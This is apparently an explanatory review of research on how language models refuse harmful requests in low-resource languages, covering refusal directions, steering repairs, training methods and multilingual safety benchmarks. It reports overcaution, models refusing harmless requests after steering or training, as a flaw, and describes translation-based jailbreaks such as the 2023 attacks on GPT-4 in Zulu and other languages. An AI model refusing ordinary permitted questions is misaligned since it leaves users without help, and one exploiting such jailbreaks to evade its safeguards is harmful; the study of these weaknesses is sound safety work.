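The English direction had some effect on refusal in all three languages, but a much weaker one in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts were also far less reliable than the English one. These results fit a gradual loss of transfer better than a rule that holds for every language.

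### Readable, but shifted down

Aziz and colleagues extended the same prompt collection to 23 languages. On average, refusal fell by half between high- and low-resource languages, but the three models differed considerably. These are the shares of harmful requests they refused:

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
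| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |

The worst single result was Qwen's in Amharic, where it refused only 4.4%.

To test whether the models had recognised the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. In several languages, the model still answered most of the harmful prompts even though the scores separated them well from the harmless ones.

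However, in all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the direction, refusal often recovered, but low-resource languages needed a larger increase. They conclude that many of these failures are failures to act.

### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

If the scores are merely too low, a few local examples should show where the line between harmful and harmless now lies. Aziz and colleagues built a repair on this idea:

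1. Compute a harm direction in each of the ten high-resource languages, and use them to reduce a prompt's activations to ten numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on those numbers, using the high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.
3. If the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, add the shared direction to the model's activations while it writes its answer. If the label is harmless, take the direction out, which makes a needless refusal less likely.

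The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and slows answers by at most about 2%. It needs no demonstrations or preference pairs, because the local examples are prompts without answers. A native speaker could probably write or correct 64 prompts in a day or two.

The main measure was selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything scores 0. For comparison, Aziz and colleagues gave the same data to two earlier methods. CAST steers a model towards refusal when a prompt's activations resemble a known pattern closely enough, and AdaSteer sets the strength of the steering separately for each prompt. These are averages over three models and six low-resource languages:

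| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44% | 10% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 60% | 53% | 6.8 |
| CAST | 52% | 18% | 33.6 |
| The repair, without local examples | 55% | 10% | 44.4 |
| The repair, with 32 local examples of each kind | 67% | 13% | 54.5 |

CAST was no better than leaving the models alone, because it made them refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. On average, the repair achieved about half of its gain without any local examples, but Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without them and rose to 41.5 with them. Skipping the local examples could therefore make a model less safe.

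The models still answered about a third of harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, so a better classifier could fix most of them. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly, but the model answered even after the method added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32%.

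GPT-4o mini labeled which answers were refusals. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of 600 answers, and its mistakes mostly made models look safer than they were. The prompts were machine-translated, but the repair also worked on a separate Indonesian test with prompts that native speakers had written or edited. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 44 to 74 percentage points on that test, depending on the model. The method needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't apply it to closed commercial models.

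Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried a method that uses neither local examples nor a classifier. It computes a direction from English prompts and raises every prompt's score along it to at least a fixed minimum. With Mistral 7B, this increased refusal of harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers, by 75 percentage points, and the model refused only 6% of harmless requests. But the method also made Llama 3 8B refuse nearly all harmless requests, and in Arabic it made Qwen2.5 7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama refuse less.

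One annotator checked 128 answers and found that most of the apparent refusals from the smaller models were statements that the model wasn't sure of the language. The same problem may affect other studies. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. Such similar rates suggest that the model was refusing more because it didn't understand the requests than because it recognized harm.

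### Less than a tenth of the English signal

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a dataset, LoDNA, from an English collection of questions that a model should not answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote each one as people in their community would put it. In one Swahili pair, the literal version is a request for help opening an "akaunti bandia" (a fake account), and the localised version uses the everyday loanword "feki".

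For each language ℓ, they computed the difference between harmful and safe prompts, r_ℓ, and measured how much of the English difference, r_en, it retained:

retained signal = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

If r_ℓ were identical to r_en, the result would be 100%. It is 0% if the two are at right angles, and negative if r_ℓ points partly the opposite way. These are the results for the literal translations, at layer 16:

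| | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than a tenth of the English signal. The localised versions gave similar figures, so literal wording was not the main problem. Consistent with the stronger Swahili signal, native speakers found that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other three languages.

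Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a concept of harm that is the same in every language. They also suggest that models understand harmful requests, but that this understanding doesn't reach whatever produces refusals. Their main example is a Swahili request to find a buyer for stolen goods, which Mistral promised to do. But the native speaker noted that the model had only a limited understanding of the question. The study is also purely correlational, because it didn't test whether changing activations changes refusals.

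### How a faint signal can separate prompts perfectly well

A model's harmfulness signal can be below 10% of its English strength and still easily distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts in English score 0 on average and harmful ones 10, and the model refuses when the score passes 5. In another language, harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 1, and scores typically vary by 0.3 around those averages.

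The formula for the retained signal compares the gap between harmful and harmless scores in the two languages. Here the gap is 1 instead of 10, so the other language retains 10%. Its average harmful and harmless scores are still more than three standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random harmful prompt will score higher than a random harmless one 99% of the time. But the model never refuses, because no harmful prompt scores near the refusal threshold of 5.

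Moving the threshold to 0.5 would catch about 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 5% of harmless ones. Finding that threshold takes little data, because with 32 examples of each kind, the estimated averages would typically be off by about 0.05.

The same numbers show why steering every prompt is risky. Adding 9 to every score would raise harmful prompts to 10, as in English, but it would also raise harmless prompts to 9, and the model would refuse everything. Something like this may have happened to Llama 3 8B in the experiment with Nigerian languages. Classifying each prompt first avoids the problem.

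A milder version of this weak signal appears in Sarvam-30B, an Indian reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied the model in English and five Indian languages. In a middle layer, each Indian language's harm direction almost matched the English one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. But the difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of only 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English. By Oppong and colleagues' formula, the retained signal is roughly 53% to 60%. Hindi and Bengali have far more text than Twi, so we would expect their signal to be stronger.

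Kompella and Mahajan also found that refusal takes shape in the last layers, along a direction almost at right angles to the harm direction. Strengthening the harm direction once, while the model read the prompt, had no lasting effect on the output. Strengthening it at every step of the answer turned 65% of the harmful answers into refusals, while the model refused only 4% of harmless requests. In this model, at least, recognising harm is an early step that does not always lead to a refusal. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, so the timing may differ in ordinary chat models.

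### Where the studies still disagree

With the invented numbers, a signal of 10% is compatible with good separation, but they don't account for a negative signal. Half of the 12 results in Oppong and colleagues' table are negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. The AUC would then normally be below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 for two of the same languages, Amharic and Swahili, in two of the same models.

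The choice of layers may explain part of this. For Llama, Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, where interfering with the direction affected refusal most, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. Comparing languages at a single layer can be misleading. In Ivanova's study, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one at layer 30 but aligned with it best around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction aligned best around layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that in three models and eight languages, signals of harm and harmlessness were concentrated in late layers, in an order that varied by model. For Qwen, however, the Aziz and Oppong studies used layers 15 and 16, so the layer is unlikely to be the reason there.

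The choice of prompts is a more likely cause of the difference between the Twi and English directions. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from different sources than their harmful ones, and those sources varied by language. The safe English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other languages from instruction datasets. Subtracting the safe average from the harmful one therefore captures differences in style and topic as well as harm. If those differences aren't the same in Twi as in English, the two directions will diverge even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. The literal and localised directions nearly coincided, with cosines of at least 0.95, but this is less meaningful because both calculations subtract the same safe average.

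The study by Aziz and colleagues has the opposite problem. It used translations of the same prompts in every language, with harmful requests from attack collections and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. Any difference in style between these sources would carry over into every language, so some of the high AUCs may come from recognising the type of prompt rather than harm.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) controlled for this better by rewriting each of 385 harmful prompts into a harmless one with the same structure and length, for instance by replacing a call for violence with a call for peace. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a separate linear probe on each language's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

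In the languages that Ifebi and colleagues class as mid-resource or higher, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models answered most harmful requests. In Swahili, the most striking case, Qwen answered 96% of the harmful prompts and Aya Expanse, another multilingual model, answered 95%. The paper calls this subthreshold activation, meaning that the model represents the harm internally but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal.

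In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers. In the lowest-resource group, the activation patterns that marked harm were also nearly orthogonal to the English ones. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in these languages the model first fails to recognize harm, and that strengthening refusal won't fix this.

Probe results elsewhere are inconclusive. When Oppong and colleagues applied a probe trained on English to the African languages, its confidence varied across layers and did not always match the retained signal. For Swahili in Mistral, the probe's confidence was high even though the retained signal was negative.

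The repair also helped in Yoruba, which is hard to explain if the models can't recognise harm in the language. With 32 local examples of each kind, selectivity rose from 3.7 to 38.6 in Qwen, from 36.2 to 64.8 in Gemma and from 11.0 to 23.5 in Llama. Perhaps the signal exists in the middle layers, where the repair operates, and fades in later layers. Or the classifier may have relied on differences in style that the matched pairs removed. Testing the repair on matched pairs in Yoruba would help decide between these explanations.

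A team working with an open model can run a similar check in its own language, using a few dozen pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the same form, written by local speakers. If the model's activations distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones but its answers don't, adjusting the refusal threshold is worth trying first. If the activations don't distinguish them at any layer, the model needs further training to recognise harm in that language.

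## Teaching refusal across languages without local examples

Ideally, a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English and a few other large languages would also refuse them in small languages, so teams working in those languages would not have to write any refusals. Researchers have come close to this with some models in Swahili and Javanese. It is much less clear whether these models still answer harmless questions.

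### Less toxic text in 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reported an early success. The researchers trained base models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each consisting of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models on opening lines that tend to draw toxic text, written in 17 languages, and sampled 25 continuations of each. Training reduced the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation from 46.8% to 3.9% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model mGPT. Llama 3 8B improved less, from 64.2% to 20.1%, probably because the researchers changed less than 2% of the parameters in their larger models.

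They traced the effect to 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons. Some of these neurons promote words on a theme, such as sex or corruption, in several languages at once. Turning all 36 down by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had also weakened these neurons across languages. Toxicity fell most in languages where mGPT represents a sentence much as it represents the English translation, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. The study included no low-resource languages because the automatic toxicity scorer did not cover them.

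Earlier studies had found that refusals carry over from English much less well. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one of their examples suggests a reason. The prompt was a threat in Spanish to kill gay people, and the trained model continued it as a news report about some deaths. This counts as a success because the continuation contains no abuse, but the model did not have to recognise the threat or refuse anything.

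Because a request for help opening a fake account contains no offensive words to suppress, the model has to work out what the user wants and decline in the user's language. It must also still help someone who asks how to report a fake account.

### A model that teaches itself

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here the two start out identical and differ only in their inputs.

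Suppose a user asks in Bengali for instructions to build a bomb. The student gets only the Bengali text. The teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Qin and colleagues found that, before any training, this extra text lowered Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate from 21.2% to 3.8% on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Training then teaches the student to respond like the teacher without seeing the extra text.

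In the on-policy version, the student writes an answer, and both models calculate their probabilities for every token in it. Training lowers the loss

(1/L) Σ_t w_t Σ_v p_S(v) log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, t is a position in it, v runs over all possible next tokens, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The inner sum is the same KL divergence that kept the Norwegian model close to its earlier self. Here it pulls the student towards a frozen teacher. Nobody has to write an answer in any language.

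The weight w_t is large where the teacher's certainty about the next token is high and the student gives that token a low probability. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at the word "cannot" and the student gives that word a 10% chance, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. At a routine word, with a certainty of 0.7 and a student probability of 80%, it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1. The weights help, but most of the improvement comes from the teacher's extra text. Llama 3's attack success rate after training was 3.3% without the weights and 2.0% with them.

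### Results in languages the training left out

Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested on six more languages. These are the attack success rates on MultiJail before and after on-policy training:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Four trained languages, average | 9.7% → 1.3% | 13.7% → 2.2% |
| Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, average | 16.1% → 1.5% | 11.8% → 1.7% |
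| Javanese | 39.4% → 5.1% | 19.7% → 16.8% |
| Swahili | 69.5% → 4.1% | 94.9% → 67.6% |

Llama achieved its results without seeing any Swahili or Javanese in this training. Qwen3 scored poorly in Swahili mainly because the test counts garbled or irrelevant answers as failures. Only 6.7% of the trained model's Swahili answers were unsafe, while 61.0% were unusable.

One Swahili prompt was about selling sex. Before refusal training, Qwen3 reasoned in English and misread the question as being about paying for a wedding. After training, its reasoning labelled the request harmful, but its Swahili answer was nonsense. Refusal training can't teach a model to write Swahili, so a team in this position needs more Swahili text first.

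GPT-4o graded the answers. Five people who checked a sample agreed with its grades more than 97% of the time, but they read the answers in English machine translation. On a second set of prompts, grading by two other models also showed large improvements over the untrained models. With GPT-5.5 as judge, however, Qwen3's advantage over an older distillation method shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4.

The results depended heavily on the choice of extra text. When the teacher received a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and the reasoning instruction, Llama 3's attack success rate was 11.6%, and its score on a general-knowledge test in 15 languages fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the student learned a shortcut. A teacher given the refusal only has to copy it, so its probabilities carry little information about why the request is harmful.

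Freezing the teacher was also important. When the researchers instead updated it by mixing in 5% of the student's weights at a time, Qwen3's attack success rate rose to 35.5%, above the untrained model's 21.7%.

### Matching the English preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, also use a model's English behaviour as the target, but they need pairs of safe and unsafe answers. For each pair they measure how strongly the model prefers the safe answer:

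gap = (1/L_s) log π(y_s | x) − (1/L_u) log π(y_u | x)

Here y_s is the safe answer, y_u is the unsafe one, and L_s and L_u are their lengths in tokens. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be more detailed, and therefore longer, than refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token in the safe answer was nearly five times as likely as one in the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so typical tokens in the two answers were about equally likely. The model's attack success rate on the same requests was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

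Training lowers the squared difference

( β × gap in the target language − gap in English )²

for each translated pair, where β is a scaling factor and the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts from changing much. DPO, by contrast, keeps rewarding a wider gap, however wide it already is.

With 100 translated pairs per language, MPO lowered Llama 3.1's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO lowered it to 14.7% on the same pairs. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap instead of the English gap as MPO's target, the rate rose to 44.5%.

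### Bringing the languages together inside the model

Another approach is to make the model represent a request in much the same way whatever its language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss to an ordinary safety-training run in one language. The loss pushes the model's representations in different languages to point in the same direction. The method needs no answers in the target languages, but according to Qin and colleagues it still depends on answers in English.

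Matching the harm direction across languages may not be enough in every model. In the Indian model Sarvam-30B, the direction representing harm was already almost the same in Hindi as in English, but the signal was weaker in Hindi.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, pass translations of the same requests through a model to find the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning rather than by language. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is layer 14 of 32. They train a small classifier on that layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using only English, Chinese and Korean. They then give the model the classifier's score as an extra input and train it to refuse or help accordingly.

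The choice of layer made a large difference. With the classifier on the final layer, the attack success rate averaged 8.0% over two tests, compared with 4.4% for ordinary preference training without a classifier. This fits Ifebi and colleagues' finding that signs of harm in Yoruba and Zulu fade in late layers.

But the classifier can only use what the model understands. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge in Swahili and then levelled off. It is also less reliable when a request only implies harm. On emoji prompts whose meaning must be inferred, attacks succeeded 11% of the time against LASA, compared with 4% against ORPO, an ordinary preference method.

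### The methods on MultiJail

Three of the four methods have results on MultiJail with similar Llama models:

| Method | Needed in Swahili | Average attack success | Attack success in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Llama 3 8B | Nothing | 21.2% → 2.0% | 69.5% → 4.1% |
| MPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 100 translated preference pairs | 31.9% → 6.0% | 37.8% → 10.8% |
| MPO without Swahili pairs, Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 21.0% → 5.3% | 46% → 28% |
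| LASA, Llama 3.1 8B | At most, translated requests for finding the layer | 21.0% → 1.7% | 46% → 8% |

The averages cover ten languages, or six in the first MPO row. The second MPO row comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained every method only on English, Chinese and Korean. MPO did much worse in Swahili with that training than when it was trained on Swahili pairs, so it seems to need some data in the target language. Self-distillation needs translated requests for the languages it trains on, but it apparently doesn't need to train on every language.

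The table doesn't show whether self-distillation or LASA is better, since neither study tested the other's method. The scores aren't strictly comparable either. On the same benchmark, before any training, Qwen2.5 7B had an attack success rate in Swahili of 99% in the self-distillation study and 56% in the LASA study. The studies probably counted garbled answers differently.

In their own study, Qin and colleagues found that self-distillation worked far better than MPO, which left Llama 3 at 11.8%. Steering the model along its refusal direction without retraining left it at 22.4%, no better than leaving the model unchanged.

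Neither comparison included Bu and colleagues' loss. *One Anchor for All* (2026) compares its proposed method with a consistency loss of this kind, but in models that also process images. A version of Gemma trained with the consistency loss had attack success rates of about 10.6%, compared with about 6% for the proposed method.

All of these methods started with models that already refused well in English, so it is hard to tell how much the training taught them to refuse and how much it drew on an ability they already had. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers first disable a model's existing refusals and then train it on refusals in 12 European languages, so the refusals that appear afterwards should mostly come from the training.

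### What the model loses

Safety training can damage a model's other abilities, and how much depends heavily on the method. These are Qin and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over languages:

| Training | Attack success | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| SFT on safe answers by GPT-4o | 8.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 41.5% | 53.1% |
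| MPO | 11.8% | 47.9% | 54.3% |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 48.2% | 58.1% |

SFT on another model's safe answers severely damaged this model's general ability, though it did less damage to the other three models in the study. Self-distillation did not damage this model, perhaps because the student learns from a copy of itself, so training changes little except its refusals. MPO and LASA also roughly preserved general ability in their developers' own tests.

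These tests can't show whether a model has become too cautious. A parent might ask in Swahili how much fever medicine would be dangerous for a two-year-old. The question resembles one about poisoning, but refusing it could leave the child untreated. A model could refuse every question like this and still score well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

The main results for self-distillation, MPO and LASA do not include how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. Qin and colleagues mention such a test but give no figures from it. Their student models may refuse too often, because the training requests came from a collection of safety tests and included few ordinary questions to answer helpfully. The trained Llama 3 also had a lower attack success rate than its teacher, 2.0% against 3.8%, which could mean that it had learned to refuse more broadly. Yang and colleagues mixed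 ordinary requests into their training, which should help, but they considered only requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

Until someone publishes these figures, a team should write its own test. Thirty harmless questions in the local language about medicines, weapons, crime and sex would be enough to expose a model that refuses whole topics.

### Refusals that make a model less safe

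Training a model on refusals from a stronger model can make it more vulnerable to attack. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including one that trained open multilingual models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered refusals raised attack success by up to 16.6 percentage points, reportedly because some were ambiguous and confused the models.

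An ambiguous refusal might say that the model can't give instructions for picking a lock, then describe in general terms how people do it. A student model that imitates such answers learns to apologise and then help. Filtering them out reduced the problem.

### Learning a language can weaken refusals

The review's second warning applies to nearly every project that adapts a model to a small language. Upadhayay and Behzadan fine-tuned aligned models on new and invented languages using only harmless data, and the models became less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that learning a new language can interfere with what a model has already learned about safety.

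The Basque experiments support the same conclusion. In the small safety test by Sainz and colleagues, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama gave unsafe answers more often after adaptation, in both English and Basque. The training data consisted of ordinary Basque text and demonstrations, so removing harmful material from it would not have prevented the decline in safety.

A team should therefore test refusals before and after adaptation, in English as well as in the new language. A drop in English refusals is a problem in itself, and it also weakens any method that uses the model's English behaviour as its target. Mixing some English refusals into the adaptation data may help to prevent a drop. It also makes sense to do the main refusal training after adaptation, which may otherwise undo it. None of the studies here tested this order against the alternatives.

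The unadapted model might also work as the teacher, since it still has all of its English safety training. But it would write the new language badly, and the student would learn to do the same because it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every word.

### Fewer and better translations

Teams that train on translated data may be able to use much less of it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project that translated preference data with Llama 3.1 405B, which kept code, formulas and web addresses intact where ordinary translation systems garble them. The developers filtered the translations for quality and used them for SFT and then DPO. The trained model performed at least as well with 40,000 filtered examples as with 200,000 unfiltered ones. The project was about alignment in general rather than refusals, and Hindi has far more text than Swahili, but a fivefold reduction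 in data is encouraging for anyone who checks translations by hand.

Results for refusals also suggest that quality matters more than quantity. Zhao and colleagues found that adding more translated pairs soon helped less with every method, and eventually made some ordinary preference methods worse. The model that writes the answers also matters. After Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 with MPO, attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time when the training answers came from GPT-4o and 13.0% when they came from a smaller open model.

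A filter for refusal data also has to check that the translated requests are still harmful. Some translation methods soften harmful or abusive text, according to the review. If a question about how to poison someone is translated as a question about how to treat poisoning, training the model to refuse it teaches the model to withhold first aid. Such a mistranslation could easily get a good general quality score, because it may be fluent. A native speaker comparing it with the English would probably notice the error within seconds.

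## How large the safety gap between languages is now

In 2023, translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu was often enough to get an answer that GPT-4 refused to give in English. Later tests have found gaps of up to 25 percentage points between English and low-resource languages, but they have also found some models that are less safe in English than in any other language tested. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers choose prompts and count failures differently.

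### The 79% from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages. Annotators labelled each answer as unsafe, a refusal or unclear. The paper became known for an attack success rate of 79%, but that figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer in any one of four low-resource languages:

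| | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| At least one of the four | 79.0% | | |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

If the results in the four languages had been independent, 84% of the requests would have succeeded in at least one language. The actual figure is close to that, so a request that failed in Zulu was almost as likely as any other to succeed in Scots Gaelic.

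The 79% rate applies to an attacker who tries four languages and needs only one to work. For someone who just uses GPT-4 in Zulu, the rate is 53%, and the average over the four languages was 35%. Later papers, including the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, often cite the 79% without this condition. The gap was large either way. When an attacker could try four languages, the rate was 21.9% for medium-resource languages and 11.0% for high-resource ones.

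Hmong looks safer than Zulu only because two thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear. In these, GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English. Of the Hmong answers that annotators could classify, 86% were unsafe, compared with 76% in Zulu. If GPT-4 had been better at Hmong without extra safety training, it might well have given more unsafe answers.

### MultiJail then and now

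MultiJail, the test behind most of the refusal-training results, also dates from 2023. It comes from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* and covers 18 categories of harm. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, questions in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages. The overall rate of unsafe content was much lower than in the GPT-4 study, averaging 10.19% for human-translated questions and 11.15% for machine-translated ones.

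*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested newer models on these questions, and the researchers labelled every answer by hand. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the questions, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, although the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

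The paper contrasts these results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023, and attributes the drop to better safeguards. This comparison is probably unfair, because the 2023 study tested the questions both alone and with an added malicious instruction, and the 83.49% most likely comes from the second, harder test. If it came from the questions alone, Swahili would account for most of the 10.19% average. Progress on plain questions since 2023 has probably been much smaller than the comparison suggests.

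### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

A model can fail a safety test in Swahili because it is generally unsafe, because it is weak in Swahili, or because the question was badly translated, and its failure rate doesn't distinguish these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 commercial models on MultiJail at up to four levels of randomness each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 3,150 prompts ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses and counted a refusal as a failure if it still included some useful detail.

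Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about each company's strongest model.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the pupils are models, and the chance that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

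σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The first bracket is the model's ability to stay safe, and the second is the difficulty of doing so. As before, σ turns the difference into a probability. This is what each term means, with invented values for one model and one prompt:

| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the model is in general | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δ_jL | How much safer this model is in this language than in English | 0 | −0.2 |
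| β_i | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ_L | Extra difficulty of the language for every model | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.5 |
| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |
| | Chance of a safe answer | σ(3) = 95% | σ(1) = 73% |

An ordinary comparison would give only the failure rates, 5% and 27%. Under the formula, half of the loss in Swahili comes from this prompt, 30% from the language and 20% from the model. A developer can fix a bad δ with more safety training in Swahili, whereas a large τ may only mean that the translation needs checking. The largest values in the study came from a question about hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up.

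The data alone don't determine how to divide the difficulty between γ and τ, because adding 0.1 to γ and subtracting 0.1 from every τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages. They assumed that τ was close to zero for these prompts and that most other values of τ were small.

Choosing these 40 anchors is the weak point of the method. In simulations designed to resemble the real data, between 3% and 27% of the chosen anchors varied in difficulty between languages, depending on how common such prompts were. When half of the simulated prompts differed in difficulty in the same direction, the procedure picked worse anchors than random choice. This uncertainty affects the explanations of failures derived from the formula, but not the failure rates themselves.

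The formula predicts well. When the researchers left out all the data for one language, it still ranked safe answers above unsafe ones with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.701 for predictions based only on each model's overall safety rate.

### Models that fail most in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English:

| Family | Configurations | Failure rate, all languages | Worst in English |
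|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 |

Counting configurations overstates how common it is for models to do worst in English, because the 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each. At standard settings, 6 of the 16 underlying models did worst in English. English also had the highest failure rate across the dataset, but Grok accounted for a quarter of the configurations and most of the extreme results.

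Grok showed a large reversal, failing 22.0% of the time in English but 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from versions that answer without reasoning first, which failed 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions failed 10.0% of the time in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in these four languages only because it misunderstood the questions, as Llama often did in Basque. They had GPT-4.1 mini search Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as a request to translate the prompt or a reply on an unrelated subject. GPT-4.1 mini found such signs in 4% of the Javanese answers and less than 2% of the Swahili ones. Excluding those answers raised the Javanese failure rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still six points below the English rate.

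The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which is good evidence that Grok really refuses more often in those languages. They checked for incomprehension only in Grok, the one model family that showed signs of the problem.

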